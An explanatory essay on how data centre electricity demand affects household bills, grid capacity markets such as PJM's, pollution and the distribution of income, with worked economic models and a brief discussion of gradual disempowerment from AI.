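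The EPRI study found that doubling data centre capacity lowered household prices by about 3.5%, and that growth between 2019 and 2024 lowered average prices by 6%. The main weakness is that motorways attract warehouses and factories as well as data centres, and these spread fixed costs in the same way. If the adjustments miss some of that effect, the estimate overstates how much data centres lowered prices. EPRI gets much of its money from electricity companies, which profit from new demand.

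Other studies are less favourable. Mamkhezri and colleagues, cited by Crampes and Estache in a paper discussed below, estimated that data centres raised Virginia's wholesale electricity prices by about 7% between 2015 and 2024. Both findings could be right, since wholesale power is only one part of a bill and the cost of wires per kilowatt-hour may have fallen. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consultancy E3, cites a Georgia Tech paper that found a small average increase in retail prices in some counties after their first data centre arrived. It also cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's finding that PJM was an exception to the pattern of prices rising less where demand grew faster.

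EPRI's data end in 2024, before PJM's capacity prices reached customers' bills. The American Public Power Association reports that EPRI pointed out that Virginia's prices had risen less than the national average in recent years. But Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Data centers were actually making electricity costs cheaper* that household prices in Virginia rose by more than 13% in the year to July 2026. Watten told Rogelberg that prices could also rise if utilities build for data centres that never open, leaving fewer customers to pay for the new equipment.

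Data centres probably lowered bills slightly in much of the country while grids had spare capacity. In PJM, which ran short of capacity, they have raised bills since 2025.

### A model of the winners and losers

In *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks* (2026), the economists Crampes and Estache explain how the effect can change over time. In their model, existing customers and a new data centre compete for the output of the same power plants. The more electricity a buyer uses, the less it values an extra unit. The price has to cover running costs and, in the long run, the cost of building capacity.

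A made-up example follows their equations. Existing customers who already use q units value one more at 30 − 0.2q cents. A data centre that already uses Q units values one more at 34 − Q cents. Each unit costs 4 cents to generate and 6 cents in capacity:

| | Before the data centre | Soon after it opens | After new plants open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 10 cents | 14 cents | 10 cents |
| Existing customers' use | 100 | 80 | 100 |
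| Data centre's use | 0 | 20 | 24 |
| Capacity | 100 | 100 | 124 |

Soon after the data centre opens, the existing customers are 360 cents worse off. They pay 4 cents more for each of the 80 units they still buy, which costs them 320 cents, and they lose another 40 by giving up 20 units that were worth more to them than the old price. The plants' owners gain 400 cents and the data centre gains 200, so moving the power produces a net gain of 240 cents even though the existing customers lose.

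Existing customers recover completely once there is enough capacity for everyone, provided the data centre pays for what it adds. New plants and lines can take several times as long to build as a data centre, so the losses in the middle column may last for years. The model leaves out the grid, including the cost of new lines.

Bargaining power also changes the result. If a regulator fully protects existing customers, the data centre and the power company in this example would agree on 24 units and negotiate a price between 10 and 22 cents. A data centre with all the bargaining power would pay 10 cents, leaving the power company no profit. A weak or corrupt regulator might let the two shift costs to everyone else, while a strong one could win most of the gains for existing customers.

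Crampes and Estache conclude that a government should sometimes refuse a data centre even if it offers to pay for its own capacity. Refusal is most likely to be justified where many residents are poor or still have no electricity, or where most of the benefits would go abroad.

### Making data centres pay their own costs

American utilities usually divide their costs among all their customers, which gives them several ways to charge households for equipment that a data centre needs. According to a review by Rivera Rivota and colleagues, Martin and Peskoe of Harvard Law School argue that utilities gain from doing so because regulators let them earn a return on what they build. A utility may charge a data centre for its own substation but charge all customers for a large new line further away, on the grounds that it benefits everybody. It may also give the data centre a discount in a secret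 contract. In 2024, customers in seven PJM states paid $4.3 billion for transmission projects that connected data centres, according to another analysis in the review.

Other customers can benefit when data centres pay more than they cost to serve. In the review, one estimate for large data centres in four states is that a typical 100 MW site paid about $3.4 million more than it cost to serve in 2025. The utility can use this surplus, about 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour at full use, to lower other customers' bills.

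Several states now require or are considering separate prices for data centres. Oregon passed a law requiring them, and Delaware paused new connections above 25 MW while it worked out a price. Such rules often make a company pay for most of the power it reserved even if it uses less, or remain a customer for a minimum number of years. Without those terms, a utility could build a plant meant to last 40 years for a customer that leaves after five.

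On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy the power they need and to pay for the necessary equipment, so that other customers don't have to. The pledge has no penalties and leaves the details to negotiations with utilities and states.

PJM's market monitor says the companies can't keep the promise under PJM's current rules. A data centre may pay the full auction price for its own capacity, but its added demand also raises the price everyone else pays. The monitor proposes that data centres without their own generation buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts.

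PJM has adopted part of this idea. In October 2026 it filed a revised plan to buy extra capacity for up to 15 years at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt-day (PJM, 2026). The plan would divide the cost among the companies that supply customers, according to how much large users' demand is growing in each area. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) backs the principle that large users should pay. But the bills would go to suppliers, so the states must still make sure suppliers charge data centres and not households.

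Bidding is due to start in March 2027. PJM first planned to buy about 6,800 MW, but utilities have since lowered their forecasts, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think PJM could need as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). PJM also wanted to cut power in emergencies to large users that had not brought new generation. The federal energy regulator rejected most of that plan because the plan intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

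### Why the highest bid may not be the best use

Richer buyers can outbid people who need the power more. Economists often assume that the benefit of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. On that assumption, a bid of 30 cents from a household with an income of $20,000 a year represents as much benefit as a bid of $3 from one with $200,000, but an auction compares only the dollar amounts. In 2024, about 24% of American households failed to pay an electricity bill in full, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues.

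The problem is even clearer where people have no electricity yet. In Crampes and Estache's model, if a poor family can't pay enough to cover the cost of its first few units of electricity, the efficient choice is not to build a plant for it. The value of the electricity is measured only by what the family can pay, even if it badly needs a light and a refrigerator.

Bids also leave out pollution unless the government taxes it. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) explains that the extra emissions from a new data centre depend on which power plants run more because of it. Over a century, a megawatt-hour of gas power causes as much warming as about 400 kg of carbon dioxide, and a megawatt-hour of coal power as much as about 950 kg. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that each tonne of carbon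 dioxide causes $190 of damage, which comes to $76 per megawatt-hour for gas and $180 for coal.

Those costs are small beside the $1,200 OpenAI earned per megawatt-hour in 2025, but larger than the entire power price a new smelter can afford. A carbon tax at this level would therefore be more likely to close a smelter on a gas or coal grid than a data centre. It would also give both a reason to buy cleaner power. Leaving pollution out of the price leads companies to generate electricity in dirtier ways than they should, but it doesn't mean the electricity should go to someone other than the data centre.

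Some of the damage falls on people who live near data centres. Many data centres keep diesel generators without emission controls for emergencies. Per unit of fuel, these emit about 33 times as much nitrogen oxide as small gas boilers. Noise measured near data centres ranges from 40 to 59 decibels, while the World Health Organization recommends less than 45 at night for road traffic. But the evidence comes from a few sites, and nobody has studied the health of a large number of neighbours.

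A factory's bid for power can also be too low because other people benefit from its work. An ammunition maker's bid reflects its profit, but not what the country would lose in a war without its ammunition. The harm from job losses is harder to measure. People who lose long-held factory jobs often earn less for many years, and their towns lose customers and tax revenue, though workers who quickly find equally good jobs lose little. The buyer of a smelter's grid connection doesn't pay for any of these losses.

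Similarly, an AI company's bid may be too low if its models help scientists make discoveries that anyone can use. These effects are a reason to correct particular prices, but they don't show in advance which industry deserves the power.

### Letting prices decide and helping people directly

Many economists would let data centres outbid other users and compensate the people who lose. In the example above, existing customers lost 360 cents while the plants' owners and the data centre gained 600 cents. The government could tax 400 cents of that gain and pay it to the existing customers, which could leave all three groups better off. If it reserved the old 100 units for existing customers instead, the data centre would stay closed and there would be no gain to share.

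Discounting electricity for everyone is also an expensive way to help the poor, because rich households usually use more. A discount of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour gives $750 a year to a large house that uses 15,000 kWh and $250 to a small flat that uses 5,000. Splitting the same $1,000 equally would give each household $500, and both would still save the full price of every kilowatt-hour they didn't use.

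Germany used a version of this in 2023, after gas prices soared. It capped the price of electricity at 40 euro cents per kWh for 80% of a household's usual consumption, and people paid the full price for the rest. A family that used less still saved the market price of each kWh it cut.

The weakness of this approach is that the compensation may never arrive. A government can approve a data centre this year and never pass the tax. Aid programmes often miss people who qualify, and owners of plants and data centres have the money to lobby against funding these programmes. Cash also does little for someone who loses a smelter job at 55, and in some countries the state can't deliver payments to families reliably. Rules that make data centres pay for new capacity are less efficient in theory, but they protect households without a new tax.

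### When machines make better use of energy than people do

In all these cases, people have something to sell that others want, usually their work. Korinek and Stiglitz (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, consider what might happen if machines could do all of that work. They warn of a "Malthusian destiny" in which machines are the growing population. The term refers to the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that a growing population on limited land would push wages down to what people need to survive.

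If machines could do any job a person can do, companies would build more of them as long as each one earned more than it cost, and competition would push wages down towards the cost of a machine that does the same work. Machines and people would both depend on a resource in fixed supply, such as land, or energy if its supply can't grow. Machines would produce more from each unit of it, so their owners could pay more, and its price would rise. People need the same resource for food, heating and housing. Someone who owns nothing but their labour would then earn less and pay more for necessities, even though total output had gone up.

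A simple calculation shows the size of these effects. Let output equal labour^0.7 × energy^0.3, where labour includes both people and machines. The economy has 100 workers and 100 units of energy, and then adds machines that do the work of 900 more people:

| | People only | With machines | With machines and ten times the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 501 | 1,000 |
| Wage per person | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
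| Price of a unit of energy | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| Energy that one wage buys | 2.3 | 0.23 | 2.3 |

In the middle column, output is five times as high, but wages have halved and a worker can buy only a tenth as much energy. How far wages fall depends on energy's share of all income. If that share were 10% instead of 30%, wages would fall by 21%.

The displacement of horses by machines is the usual comparison, but it is a poor guide to what would happen to people, because horses couldn't own land, vote or learn another job. Around 1915 the United States had more than 25 million horses and mules, and growing their feed took about a quarter of its cropland. Tractors and lorries then did the same work more cheaply, farmers used the land for other things, and by 1960 only about 3 million of the animals were left.

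The result holds only if machines are cheap to build and can replace people in nearly all paid work, including work where customers prefer a human. It also requires that the scarce resource stays scarce, that most people own little of the resource or the machines, and that the government does not share out the gains.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that governments would share the gains. They argue that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. If AI took over those roles one by one, leaders would have less reason to listen to everyone else, and people would find it harder to make them listen, even if no AI system rebelled.

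A government that relies on income tax loses revenue when households can't afford the electricity they need to heat their homes and keep working. If most of its revenue came from data centres, it would lose little by cutting off a suburb to keep the servers running. Some oil-rich states already take little notice of their citizens for a similar reason. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, but it had strong institutions before it found the oil. If the comparison holds, people would need to secure their share before they lost their bargaining power.

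### How people could keep a share

If the energy supply grows as fast as labour, the wage stays at its original 0.70, as the last column of the table shows. As long as developers can keep building plants that produce power at a cost of $50 to $100 per megawatt-hour, competition should eventually bring the price back near that level, even if AI companies would pay $1,000. The supply of land is harder to expand, and Murphy's calculation about waste heat implies that energy use on Earth must also stop growing at some point.

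Shared ownership would work even if supply were fixed. In the middle column, the owners of the energy receive 150. If the 100 people owned it equally, each would get 1.50 from energy and 0.35 in wages, a total of 1.85. Before the machines arrived, wages and energy together came to 1.00 per person. People could therefore become much richer without owning any machines. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue.

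A tax could achieve the same thing. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that under plausible conditions governments could compensate the losers without discouraging production. A tax on land is the standard case, because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it. In the example, a 23% tax on the energy owners' income would be enough to restore wages to their old level. Energy is less suitable than land, since people have to build power plants and a heavy tax would deter them. Taxing the value of scarce sites and grid connections would be safer.

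A government could also reserve some energy for each person and let people sell what they don't use. Half a unit each would be worth 0.15 before the machines arrive and 0.75 afterwards. That gain of 0.60 is more than the 0.35 each worker loses in wages. Unlike a fixed cash payment, the entitlement gains value as energy becomes scarcer. It also gives people a reason to save energy, which ordinary rationing does not.

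Each of these protections except new supply depends on a government that enforces it, so none of them fully answers Kulveit and colleagues.

### How far away this is

Present energy use is far from this case. Data centres use about 59 kWh a year per person on Earth, compared with roughly 15,000 kWh per person for all final energy use. Human bodies, at about 100 watts each, use around 7,000 TWh of food energy a year, 15 times the electricity that all data centres use.

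The competition for land is smaller still. A square kilometre of solar farm produces roughly 70 GWh a year, so generating all the electricity that data centres used in 2025 would take about 7,000 square kilometres. The world has about 16 million square kilometres of cropland. Generating what data centres would use in 2035 under the IEA's central projection would take an area equal to only about 0.1% of that.

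Electricity makes up about 2% of an average American household's spending, so if its price doubled, the household's income would buy about 2% less. The loss would be larger for poor families, and larger still if food and other goods became more expensive to produce. In PJM, higher capacity prices can add $27 a month to a bill, a loss of 1.6% for a household with a $20,000 income. The cause is a shortage of power plants, which developers can still build. When Bangladesh and Pakistan could not afford enough gas in 2026, the buyers who outbid them were mostly importers in richer countries, not AI companies.
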